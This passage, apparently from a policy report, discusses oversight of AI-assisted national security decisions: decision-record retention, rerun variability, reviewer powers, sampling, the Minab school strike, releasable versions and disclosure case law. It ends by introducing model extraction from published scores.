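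Deciding how long to keep these records is harder. According to the Dutch interior ministry's covering note to its minister (Ministerie van BZK, *Kamerbrief inzake aanbieding rapport nr. 84 van de CTIVD over de verwerking*, 2026), the country's intelligence reviewers announced an inquiry in September 2024 and delivered their report in June 2026, nearly 21 months later. An agency that deleted its logs after a year would have had little left to show them. But decision records also contain sensitive data about people who may be innocent, and the reviewers listed keeping data too long among the faults they found. An agency can reduce this conflict by moving old records out of operational systems, letting only reviewers open them, and setting a deletion date that leaves time for an inquiry.

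### Why a rerun may give a different answer

When the record is thin, a reviewer can reproduce the hypothetical scoring model's result if the agency kept the inputs, since the same inputs and weights always give 0.73. If she takes the inputs from live databases instead, she may get a different score. Suppose the port-call database has since deleted its older entries. Without its suspicious port history, the ship scores 0.38, and the model appears never to have flagged it.

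A language model can produce different texts from the same prompt because it usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. If a rerun has a 99.9 per cent chance of matching the original at each token, a 700-token memo has about a 50 per cent chance (0.999⁷⁰⁰) of coming out identical. Most differences will be harmless changes of wording, but an early one can lead the model to a different recommendation.

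Many systems let the user switch off the random choice so the model always picks the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different text. Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add a long list slightly affects the total. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can change with how busy the servers are. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

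The provider may also have changed the model without changing its name, or withdrawn it. An agent that repeats its searches gets whatever the databases hold today.

An agency can remove some of these causes by storing the settings and the tool results, so that a reviewer can give the agent the old results instead of letting it search again. The agency can also require the vendor, by contract, to keep retired versions of the model available for as long as an inquiry might take. The reviewer should still run the file many times. If 18 of 20 runs recommend inspection, the original recommendation was typical of the model. If only two do, it was either a fluke or caused by something missing from the record. Either way, the stored output is the only evidence of what the model wrote on the day.

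### How reviewers get access

The powers of oversight bodies differ in timing and in reach.

| Body | When it acts | How it gets information |
|---|---|---|
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | During and after operations | Direct access to the systems of the two intelligence services |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Judicial commissioners approve certain warrants beforehand; inspectors check afterwards | Agencies must provide what the commissioner's office needs |
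| NSIRA (Canada) | Afterwards | Information held by any federal department, except cabinet confidences |
| Inspectors general (US) | Mostly afterwards | Their own agency's records; the defense secretary can stop some inquiries but must explain this to Congress |
| Intelligence committees (US) | During and after operations | The executive must keep them informed; they can issue subpoenas |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Advice beforehand, review afterwards | Documents and staff, including classified material; subpoenas to outsiders through the attorney general |

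The most useful published findings come from the Netherlands, where the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) checks whether the civilian and military services, the AIVD and MIVD, obey the law. CTIVD's *Automated OSINT* (2022) reviewed the services' tools for searching open sources, and its legal framework covers the reliability of data as well as automated analysis. CTIVD (2022) explained that a single search can consult hundreds of sources, including location data from phones and leaked data from social media users. Writing only "open-source search" in the inputs field would therefore be too vague for a reviewer.

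The committee's 2026 report on bulk datasets, which are large collections mostly about people who are not under investigation, was harsher. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom summarized it in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in* (2026). The committee found that too many people had access to too much data, and that the services kept data too long and used some of it for purposes the law does not allow. It made thirteen recommendations. Many of the faults stemmed from technical management and weak internal checks on who had seen what. The services are now extending their internal logs.

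An oversight body can have access to a service's systems and still not get an answer to its questions. CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* examines the filters that the services apply to untargeted interception. In some cases the services are allowed to keep only metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. The committee reported that it was unclear whether they did so in practice, and that some checks that would help the filters work properly were missing.

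Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviewed how the country's border agency selects air passengers for closer checks, partly by computer. It found that the border agency did not document its selections well enough for anyone to verify that they all complied with the law. The invented vessel model similarly selects ships for closer checks.

In Britain, the commissioner's office oversees powers such as interception, so it reviews AI mainly when an agency applies a model to material gathered with those powers, as with the intercept match. It might never examine a model that used only transponder signals and port records.

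American oversight bodies have broad formal powers but serious capacity problems. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. That month he also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one of its five members and no quorum. Anyone planning to rely on the board should first confirm that it has a quorum.

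The board was small even before that. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, reported that it had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. Since its creation in 2007, the board had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups. The article praised its surveillance reports but argued that it was not equipped to oversee all national security AI. The article also called for Congress to state explicitly that an AI oversight body may see underlying data, training and testing processes, and models. This is sensible because a right to "documents" may not let a reviewer query a model.

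Congress itself depends heavily on the Pentagon's cooperation. According to The Atlantic, as relayed by the Russian regional news site 72news.ru in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a memo of 3 March required the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to personally approve any Pentagon support for congressional visits to the Central Command region. The Pentagon then reportedly turned down requests to visit bases from senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican.

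Many countries have a gap in their oversight of data that agencies buy from companies. The interface paper *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies* reports a survey of oversight practitioners from eleven democracies. All but one delegation said they are not told when an agency signs a new contract for commercial data, and none has binding power to delay or block one. If the invented vessel's port history came from a data broker, a reviewer might first learn of the contract from the inputs field of a decision record.

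### What a sample of 300 decisions can show

No oversight body can read every file, but it can estimate the fault rate from a random sample. Suppose an inspector general draws 300 decisions at random and finds no faults. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 sound files in a row would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5 per cent. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files, so pushing it down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. If she finds one fault in her 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

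The calculation assumes that she draws the files herself from a complete, numbered log. If the agency picks them, the result is meaningless. If ten files are missing, she should count them as faults, because someone may have removed them deliberately.

A sample with no faults can still miss a good deal of harm. In 100,000 decisions a year, a fault rate just under 1 per cent means nearly 1,000 faults. The faults may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 decisions concern ships with crews of a particular nationality, and all 200 are wrong. A random sample of 300 decisions has a 55 per cent chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of including none of them. A reviewer can guard against this by drawing a separate sample for each group of concern and by reading every file on the gravest decisions, such as seizures.

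A reviewer can also miss the fault in a file she reads. If she recognizes only half of the faulty files, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the true rate below about 2 per cent, not 1. She cannot find faults that leave no trace in the record. A sample of flagged ships also leaves out any smugglers the model cleared.

### OpenAI's offer to oversight bodies

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a programme to help institutions oversee government use of AI for national security. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), authorized reviewers should be able to understand how AI contributed to a decision while classified and private information stays protected. The company plans to spend a year on the work and will give democratic governments' oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also pilot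 tools that help reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind AI-assisted decisions, all of which are fields in the decision record.

OpenAI's claim that manual oversight of government AI "cannot scale" is only partly true. By the sampling calculation, a reviewer needs about 300 files to put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the fault rate, whether the agency makes ten thousand decisions a year or ten million. But a sample is a poor way to find the 200 bad decisions about one nationality, or a single catastrophic one. Software that searches every record for old data, missing approvals or four-second reviews could do much better.

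The obvious objection is that OpenAI sells AI to governments and would be equipping the people who check its customers. Some of the decisions under review will have relied on OpenAI's own models. A reviewer who used an OpenAI model to examine them might miss the same things, since a model that overlooked the jamming notice while writing a memo could overlook it again while auditing the memo. An office that builds its methods around donated credits will also have to pay or rebuild those methods when the credits run out, and may be slow to criticize the donor.

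OpenAI's announcement disclaims any oversight role for the company and leaves judgments about lawfulness to the authorized bodies. Those bodies will control the evidence, outputs and findings, which only authorized officials will be able to see. The tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", and OpenAI promises to consult civil society and technical experts. These safeguards protect the confidentiality and ownership of the findings but do less about shared blind spots. The phrase "where feasible" also lets OpenAI decide how easily a body could switch to a competitor.

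The announcement names no participating institution. An oversight body that joins could protect itself by planting known faults in old files and comparing how many its staff find with OpenAI's tool, with another supplier's tool and without either. It could also have people read a random sample of the files the tool passed. The money is modest, equal to about two-fifths of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2023 budget and about 2 per cent of the $214.9 million that Just Security reports for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

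### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March and has not published it. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article that appeared in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account. It relies on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the investigation, so its details are provisional.

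The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Walls separated the two by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. Planners loaded the site and other candidates into Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining military data, and the site came out among the recommended targets for the first day.

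The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No one in these accounts claims that an AI system mistook the school for a military building. The officials describe automation bias, in which staff trusted the software to make a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility.

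Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls on the inquiry to examine how AI may have been used at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. That would require records of each step.

| Question | What reports say | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the site a target? | An old label as a Guard facility, or a commander thought to be present | The inputs as they stood in February, with sources and dates |
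| Who knew that the data were old? | An analyst's note from 2019; warnings to re-verify old intelligence | The note, the warnings, and who received them |
| What did Maven contribute? | The site emerged among the recommended targets | Maven's version, its ranking of the site, and any alerts |
| What did staff think Maven had checked? | Some expected it to flag outdated data | The screens and instructions they saw |
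| How long did people look? | Work on target lists that once took hours took minutes | Opening and approval times for each person |
| Who looked for civilians? | No one from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site | The steps that staff skipped, and who decided to skip them |

The accounts conflict on the first of these questions. Bloomberg's sources point to the old label. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both could be true, but they imply different failures. Correcting an outdated label requires newer imagery, while checking a report about a commander requires a second source. An investigator could settle the matter by reading the target file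 if it preserved its inputs.

Dates matter in the same way. Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026) in March. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a Times report that the imagery was about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. Either the military's image was older than reported or somebody misread it, and an image identifier in the record would show which.

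Whether officials were warned bears on their legal blame. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings that outdated intelligence needed to be re-verified, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The UN mission concluded that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which the mission considers a war crime. Its report is not legally binding, and the State Department rejected it, as the Associated Press reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A log of who received which warning, and when, would be some of the best evidence for or against recklessness. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran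 school strike*, but people with reason to fear blame may remember a warning differently from how a log recorded it.

The analyst's note is a harder case, because even a complete record of the February decision might not have contained it. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an "information-pooling bias", in which teams are more likely to share what most members already know than what only one member knows. Separate databases make this bias worse. The inputs field should therefore list the systems that nobody searched as well as those that were searched.

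An investigator could not learn much by rerunning the target through Maven today. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The current version might catch the error, but that would not show what the February version displayed. Random sampling would also have been unreliable. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a random sample of 300 from 1,000 files would have had a 70% chance of missing this one. A reviewer who did draw the file would have found a military label and perhaps nothing to question, unless the warnings or the note were attached.

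NDTV reported that the revised targeting doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. An inquiry has to know what was on a commander's screen to hold the commander to that responsibility. Before the war, Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, reducing Central Command's from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review by such a team would have raised doubts about the site, but it would have left a document with a name on it.

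Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation into the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months, and that the Pentagon planned to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. In late November, 72news.ru still listed the cause of the strike as undisclosed. A clause in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days would not begin while it does so.

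## Preparing a version for readers without full clearance

Some of the people with the most at stake in a decision lack the clearance that lets a reviewer read the whole decision record. In the invented example, the boarding party found no contraband, and the owner of Vessel 4417 wants to know why a patrol boat stopped his ship. The agency can give him a *releasable version*, a rationale edited so that readers with less clearance, or none, may see it.

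The editor marks each statement, traces it to its source, removes or generalizes secret details, checks what the remaining statements reveal together, and gets approval. The main US rules for this are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still governs classified information.

### From the full rationale to a draft

The order requires agencies to indicate which portions of a classified document are classified, at what level, and which are unclassified. American agencies call this *portion marking* and usually do it with an abbreviation in front of each paragraph, such as (S) for secret or (U) for unclassified. Section 2001.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires markings to leave no doubt about whether information is classified. In a rationale, the secret may be a single clause, so the editor should mark each statement rather than each paragraph.

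Marking alone doesn't catch everything, so the editor also has to trace each statement back through the decision record. This table does that for the longer of the vessel's two rationales.

| Statement (invented example) | First mark | Depends on the intercepted call? | In the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model matched a call of 2 April to this ship | S | Yes | Remove or generalize |
| Transponder gap on 3 May, 02:10 to 08:10 | U | No | Keep |
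| Suspicious port history, 14 months old | U | No | Keep |
| Change of owner on 11 March | U | No | Keep, or drop as unimportant |
| Score 0.73, threshold 0.50 | U | Yes, through the total | Remove |
| Cleared on 12 April at 0.27 | U | Yes, through the total | Remove the score |
| Another ship may have a similar name | U | Yes | Remove |
| Have a linguist listen to the call | S | Yes | Remove |

Similar ship names are on the list of innocent explanations only because a language model matched a conversation to a ship by name. Although it is no secret that ships can have similar names, a shipowner who read this explanation would wonder what the agency had heard.

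Anyone who summarizes classified material must carry its markings into the new document and list the sources, so a record of both should already exist. If an allied service had supplied the call, the agency would also have to protect it at least as strongly as the ally required.

The editor can then choose among three formats. A portion-marked document suits a cleared colleague who needs to know which parts she may repeat to others. A *tear line* separates the full report, above the line, from a version below it that gives the substance without revealing sensitive sources. The agency can detach the lower version and send it to, say, a port authority. A *classified annex* puts the secret part in a separate document. The order calls this an addendum and requires one, whenever practicable, when only a small portion of an otherwise unclassified document is classified. The vessel case fits that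 description well, since only one of its four inputs is secret. But if the main document mentions the annex, its readers learn that some information is being withheld from them.

### Checking for compilation

The *compilation* rule allows individually unclassified items to be classified when combined. Under the order, the combination must reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not reveal and that meets the standards for classification.

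Suppose the editor deletes the call but leaves in the score of 0.73, and the agency has published the model's starting value and its three unclassified weights in a guide for shipping companies. The owner can do this sum:

- what the published inputs add up to: −5.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = −1.5, or a score of 0.18
- what the actual score implies: ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 1.0
- the difference: 1.0 − (−1.5) = 2.5

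He now knows there is a fourth input that counts for more than any of the other three. The April score also reveals this. Without the gap, the port history and the change of owner produce a score of 0.03, but the ship scored 0.27 on 12 April, so the secret input was already raising its score.

The editor therefore has to compare the draft with everything the agency has already released, including notices to other people. An owner with twenty ships may have received twenty notices. Nobody can remember all of that, so a simple precaution is to give the draft to a colleague who has not seen the file and ask what she can work out. Leaks that take many queries or a computer to find require technical tests.

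### Who approves it

A person who only copies or summarizes classified information does not need the authority to classify it. That person can delete the reference to the intercept, because the deleted statement stays secret. Replacing the reference with "communications" requires someone to decide that the vaguer statement no longer needs protection. Unless a classification guide already covers the vaguer statement, that decision belongs to the official who classified the information, if still in the post, or to a successor or supervisor with the necessary authority. The same official should approve the whole draft, because a compilation of unclassified statements can itself be classified.

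Under the order, nobody may classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The most embarrassing fact in the vessel's file is that no linguist had listened to the call before the boarding. The official may withhold that fact if disclosing it would reveal the call, but not because it makes the agency look careless. If officials have significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified. Staff with authorized access are "encouraged and expected" to challenge markings they believe are wrong, and agencies must provide an impartial official or panel to hear them. The screening officer could bring such a challenge.

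### Using AI to edit the release

An editor with a long file may want a language model to write the first draft. In Notice 2026-01, issued on 30 March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the US National Archives that oversees classification across the government, bars staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such material (ISOO, 2026). The ban also covers *controlled unclassified information*, which is unclassified material that agencies must still protect. If the crew list were controlled, for example, the editor could not paste the file into a public chatbot even after deleting the intercept.

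ISOO advises agencies to consult their chief information officer, chief information security officer, classification staff, IT staff and the manager of their controlled-information programme before deciding what a system may receive. It also sorts systems into types, and two of its definitions need care. A "closed" system has fixed behaviour and gives consistent output for identical inputs, and ISOO's examples include pre-trained models without updates. But a language model may give different outputs for the same input even when its weights are fixed, so one clean draft does not guarantee that the next will be clean. An "asymmetric" system takes in outside material, such as web pages, without passing on what the user provides. If such a system searches the live web for the shipowner, the search sends his name out, so the agency should find out how a product sold as asymmetric gets its material.

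The notice does not make anyone responsible for marking what an AI system writes, and no later notice on ISOO's list (2026) has AI in its title. The closest rule is in the executive order, which requires anyone who applies markings taken from source material to be identified by name and position, or by a personal identifier, and to have training at least every two years. Those duties make sense only for a human, so the natural reading is that the person who puts the model's text into a document must mark it and be identified as having done so, though ISOO has not confirmed this.

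That person can't rely on the sources' markings alone. A model may paraphrase a secret sentence and drop its marking. It may also combine two hundred unclassified port reports into a new finding that no classification guide covers. The order has a procedure for a comparable situation that agencies could apply here. When an employee without classification authority originates information that seems to need classifying, the employee must protect it and send it to an agency with that authority, which then has 30 days to decide.

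### Three ways to handle the missing reason

The three reasons left in the edited draft are true, but they were not enough for a flag, and no marking rule solves this problem. The agency has three obvious ways to word the notice.

| Wording (invented example) | Secrecy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| "We stopped your ship because of a transponder gap, its port history and a recent change of owner." | Good, unless the reader can compare ships | Misleading, because these reasons were not enough |
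| "Those reasons were not enough. The decision also depended on information we cannot disclose." | Reveals that secret information exists | True, but gives the owner nothing further to answer |
| "The decision also depended on information about communications." | Reveals the kind of source | True, and the owner can answer it in part |

Omitting the secret reason without saying so protects it only until someone compares cases. If ten of the owner's other ships had the same three features last season and nobody stopped them, he can guess that there was another reason. The omission also misleads other readers. A partner navy that received this wording below a tear line might start stopping every ship with those three features, although the model would clear them all. A judge who saw nothing else would have to decide whether three weak grounds justified a boarding, and could be wrong either way.

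The second wording is honest if a deletion test supports it, as it does here. But the gap and the port history were just as necessary, so calling the secret information "the decisive reason" would overstate its part. Also, if the agency includes the sentence only in notices where it is true, anyone whose notice lacks it can infer that the agency has nothing secret on him. The agency could prevent this by putting "we may have relied on undisclosed information" in every notice, but then recipients would learn nothing from it.

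The word "communications" gives the owner a little information he can use to respond. He could point out that another ship has almost the same name, or that a former captain still uses the company's phone. The word may also prompt a smuggler to change phones. How much harm the disclosure does depends on the case, because people generally know that agencies intercept calls but may not know whose calls are intercepted.

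For an ordinary notice, the second wording seems the best of the three. The first is hard to defend when the reader is the person the decision affected. But some courts have found that even the second gives that person too little information.

### The essence of the grounds

ZZ, a French and Algerian national, lived lawfully in the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2005 with his British wife, with whom he had eight children. The government excluded him while he was in Algeria, and in 2006 it refused him entry on grounds of public security. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court that can hear secret evidence. SIAC wrote an open judgment and a closed one that he was not allowed to see (*ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2013).

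The open judgment was a longer version of the second wording in the vessel example. In it, SIAC said it was satisfied that he had been involved with the Armed Islamic Group network in 1995 and 1996. It also disclosed that belongings of his had been found in Belgium, in premises where there were weapons. On other allegations, such as those about his travels and contacts, SIAC found some of his account credible but rejected his denials for reasons "explained only in the closed judgment". SIAC acknowledged that he had seen "little of the case against" him, and that what he had seen did not concern the critical issues.

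The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this was not enough. A government may withhold some grounds, but only as far as is strictly necessary, and it must tell the person the essence of the reasons, according to the court's own summary, *The essence of the reasons for a decision refusing entry* (2013). The national court must also be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and the state must prove that disclosure would in fact compromise its security, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*. When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal distinguished evidence from grounds. It held that the need to keep evidence confidential affects how the government tells the person the essence of the grounds but cannot justify leaving the essence out, as WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports.

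Given that distinction, the vessel's third wording is weak because "communications" names the type of evidence but not the allegation. Suppose the people on the call discussed moving cargo between ships at sea. The agency could tell the owner, "We had information that your ship would take on contraband at sea," without saying how it knew. The owner could answer that with fuel records or a log of the voyage. If only four people knew of the plan, they may still work out that somebody was listening. But this wording comes closer to what the court required and may reveal less about the method.

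The ruling concerned EU citizens' right to move between member states, and the court did not specify how much detail the "essence" must contain. Judging the Charter, a resource on EU fundamental rights, argues that the judgment should apply widely because it describes the right to a remedy in broad terms.

A later Hungarian case supports that view. In 2019, the immigration authority withdrew GM's refugee status, relying on an opinion from two security agencies that he endangered national security. The opinion gave no reasons. Hungarian law let him or his lawyer request access to the secret material but barred them from using it in any proceedings. *Withdrawal of international protection further to a danger to national security* (2022), the court's summary of the case, states that the person or his representative must be able to learn "the substance of the decisive elements" in the file. Letting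 them read material that they cannot use does not meet that standard.

The Court of Justice also held that the immigration authority had to have all the relevant information, assess it for itself and give full reasons. Hungary could not require it to rely on an unexplained opinion. An AI score can have much the same effect as such an opinion. If an intelligence agency sent a port authority only "0.73, inspect", and the law required the port to detain the ship, nobody there could give reasons for the detention. GM's case was about asylum, so it would not decide a dispute over a ship. The judgment also allows particular information to be withheld if disclosing it would endanger the state "in a direct and specific manner".

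### Opaque models and protected formulas

The same court has ruled directly on screening software. An EU directive requires national units to check air passengers' booking data against police databases and "pre-determined criteria". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), these criteria are algorithms that flag passengers who match abstract profiles drawn from past and current investigations. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. The court upheld the directive in June 2022, a decision the campaign group EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). But the court interpreted the directive narrowly. For flights within the EU, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) held that a country cannot process the data without a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

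The court held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the court's concern about "the opacity which characterises the way in which artificial intelligence technology works". The judges reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why a program had picked a passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective remedy. A passenger need not see the criteria at the administrative stage but must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at risk.

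Verfassungsblog calls the passage on machine learning ambiguous and reads it as allowing such models only under very strict conditions. The invented vessel model would probably meet those conditions, because its weights stay fixed until a person changes them and anyone with access can read them. It is less clear whether the language model that matched the call would meet them. It doesn't rewrite its own criteria, so the ban on self-learning systems may not cover it, but the court's reason for worrying about opacity fully applies.

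*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) goes furthest on what an explanation must contain, though it is a consumer credit case rather than a security case. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had found her a poor risk. The credit firm told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed a trade secret protected the rest. The information it gave her even indicated that her credit was very good.

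The Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If the real profile differed from the one the firm described, the firm had to explain how it had reached the real one. The firm had to give an explanation even if the process was complex, but a formula or an account of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

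They also ruled that a firm that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not decide this in advance with a law that generally put trade secrets first.

This case protects customers from companies, and the right it interprets covers automated decisions about people. Data protection law of this kind does not cover national security work, so the vessel's owner could not rely on it. Its ideas are still useful to an agency writing a notice, especially the counterfactual, which tells the owner something he can check without implying that the listed reasons were enough. Combined with the essence of the grounds, it might read:

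> This is an invented example. A computer model recommended inspecting your ship, and an officer decided to board it. We found no contraband. The model would not have recommended the inspection if your transponder had been working between 02:10 and 08:10 on 3 May, or if your ship's port record, then 14 months old, had been clean. You can challenge either point. We also had information, from a source we cannot disclose, that your ship would take on contraband at sea. Software linked that information to your ship, and nobody checked the link before the boarding.

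The notice leaves out the change of owner, which made no difference to the result. The official who approves the notice would have to consider whether its last sentence hints at an intercepted call. If it does, the agency may have to remove the sentence, but it should then tell the court what it removed and why.

### The American no-fly list

American courts have required less. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen US citizens and permanent residents complained that airlines had refused to let them board and that the government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on its no-fly list. A federal judge in Oregon held that this violated their right to due process. She ordered the government to devise a procedure that gave them notice and reasons, and suggested that it could provide unclassified summaries or disclose the information to lawyers with clearances.

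The government began telling such people whether they were on the list, and giving those who asked an unclassified summary of the reasons when it thought it could. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the new procedure as applied to the four remaining plaintiffs, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence. So in the United States a summary may omit part of the basis for a listing if the court accepts the security grounds, whereas the European rulings require disclosure of the substance of whatever was decisive.

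*Kashem* concerned the treatment of four people and did not approve every possible summary. It also gives little help to foreigners abroad, who might include the owner of the invented vessel. But the government cannot always end a challenge by taking the person off the No Fly List. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a man's case could continue even though the government had removed him from the list and declared that it would not put him back based on current information.

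In an earlier no-fly case, the government's refusal to explain kept a clerical error hidden for years. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, was handcuffed at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued, and the government resisted disclosure until the trial in December 2013 revealed that an FBI agent had misread a form in 2004 and ticked the wrong boxes. A sentence telling her which list the agent had nominated her for might have exposed the mistake within weeks.

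### Advocates, judges and public reports

When an agency won't tell someone the reasons for a decision, it can let somebody else examine them on that person's behalf. Britain's *special advocates* are lawyers who see the closed evidence and represent the excluded person in closed hearings. The rules in *ZZ* let them cross-examine witnesses and argue for more disclosure, and require the government to hand over material that helps the excluded person's case. If the government refuses a court order to give the person a summary, the court can stop it from relying on the withheld point or require it to make a concession.

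Once special advocates have seen the closed material, they cannot discuss the case with the person without the court's permission, and the government can object to each request. The person can still write to them through a lawyer, but without the court's directions they can only acknowledge the message. In the vessel's case, an advocate could discover that no linguist had listened to the call, which might be enough to win. But she could not ask the owner whether another ship in the port had a similar name, and he would not know that it mattered.

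A judge who sees the whole file can test more than either of them. She can, for example, order the agency to rerun the model without the intercept, and she can check whether the summary matches the file. In *ZZ*, the English Court of Appeal read SIAC's two judgments together and found the reasoning easily sufficient, but ZZ himself couldn't answer it. For that reason, the Court of Justice held in GM's case that a court's access cannot replace access by the person or his adviser. The Court treated a cleared adviser as one acceptable method among several, so a government can also meet the standard with a good summary.

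If the agency publicly reported that 15 of its 215 flags had been right, the owner could use the figure to argue that a flag alone is weak evidence, but the report would not tell him why his ship was flagged. Just Security says the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's work is no substitute for notifying the individuals affected. Oversight reports can also stay secret. Critics, including one of the board's members, faulted it for not seeking declassification of its report on XKeyscore, a National Security Agency programme. Just Security recommends that any AI oversight body be required to seek declassification of its reports.

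Of these substitutes, only the advocate argues the person's side, so an agency that withholds the essence of its reasons should at least accept an advocate. For the advocate's arguments to be useful, a judge also needs access to the withheld material to check the agency's answers.

### How much to withhold, and for how long

The agencies' case for secrecy is strongest when the source is still producing intelligence. An intercept is useful only while people keep talking on the line, and a smuggler who sees the word "communications" in a notice may stop within the hour. That can hurt future victims, who have no legal representation in the proceedings. An ally whose information appears in a court file may stop sharing, and the executive order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information causes damage. Agencies also worry about what readers can piece together. One notice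 may be harmless, but a criminal network that collects fifty of them can learn which ships the model does and doesn't monitor.

Critics reply that the people who decide what to withhold often have something to lose from disclosure. The order forbids using secrecy to hide mistakes, but outsiders can rarely show that this has happened because the proof is in the withheld file. Just Security argues that notice gives people the information they need to challenge biased or inaccurate decisions in court, and that the government has used secrecy to thwart such review.

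Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the file. The danger to a source can justify withholding the recording, the phone number and the date of the call. It seldom justifies withholding the allegation itself, and it doesn't justify implying that three weak reasons were enough. An agency that claims an exception should have to explain to a judge what harm disclosing the particular sentence would do, as the European rulings require.

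The danger of disclosure also fades over time. The order requires officials who classify information to set a date or event for its declassification, generally within ten years unless its sensitivity calls for longer. For the intercept, the event could be the end of the smuggling investigation. The owner would get the cautious notice in the first month and a fuller one once the intercepted line was no longer in use. The agency would have to write the second notice knowing that he had kept the first.

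## Checking what an explanation reveals about data and models

The numbers in a rationale can reveal more than its wording, although officials reviewing it for release look mainly for secrets in the wording. A series of explanations that each passed review on a different day can also reveal more. The one-hour rationale for the invented vessel lists the ship's score and its score with each of the four inputs removed in turn, and those five numbers are enough to rebuild the whole model.

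### Rebuilding the vessel model from its scores

*Model extraction* means rebuilding a model, or its decision rule, from its answers. Taking ln(s / (1 − s)) turns a score s back into the vessel model's total, so each score gives one equation:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

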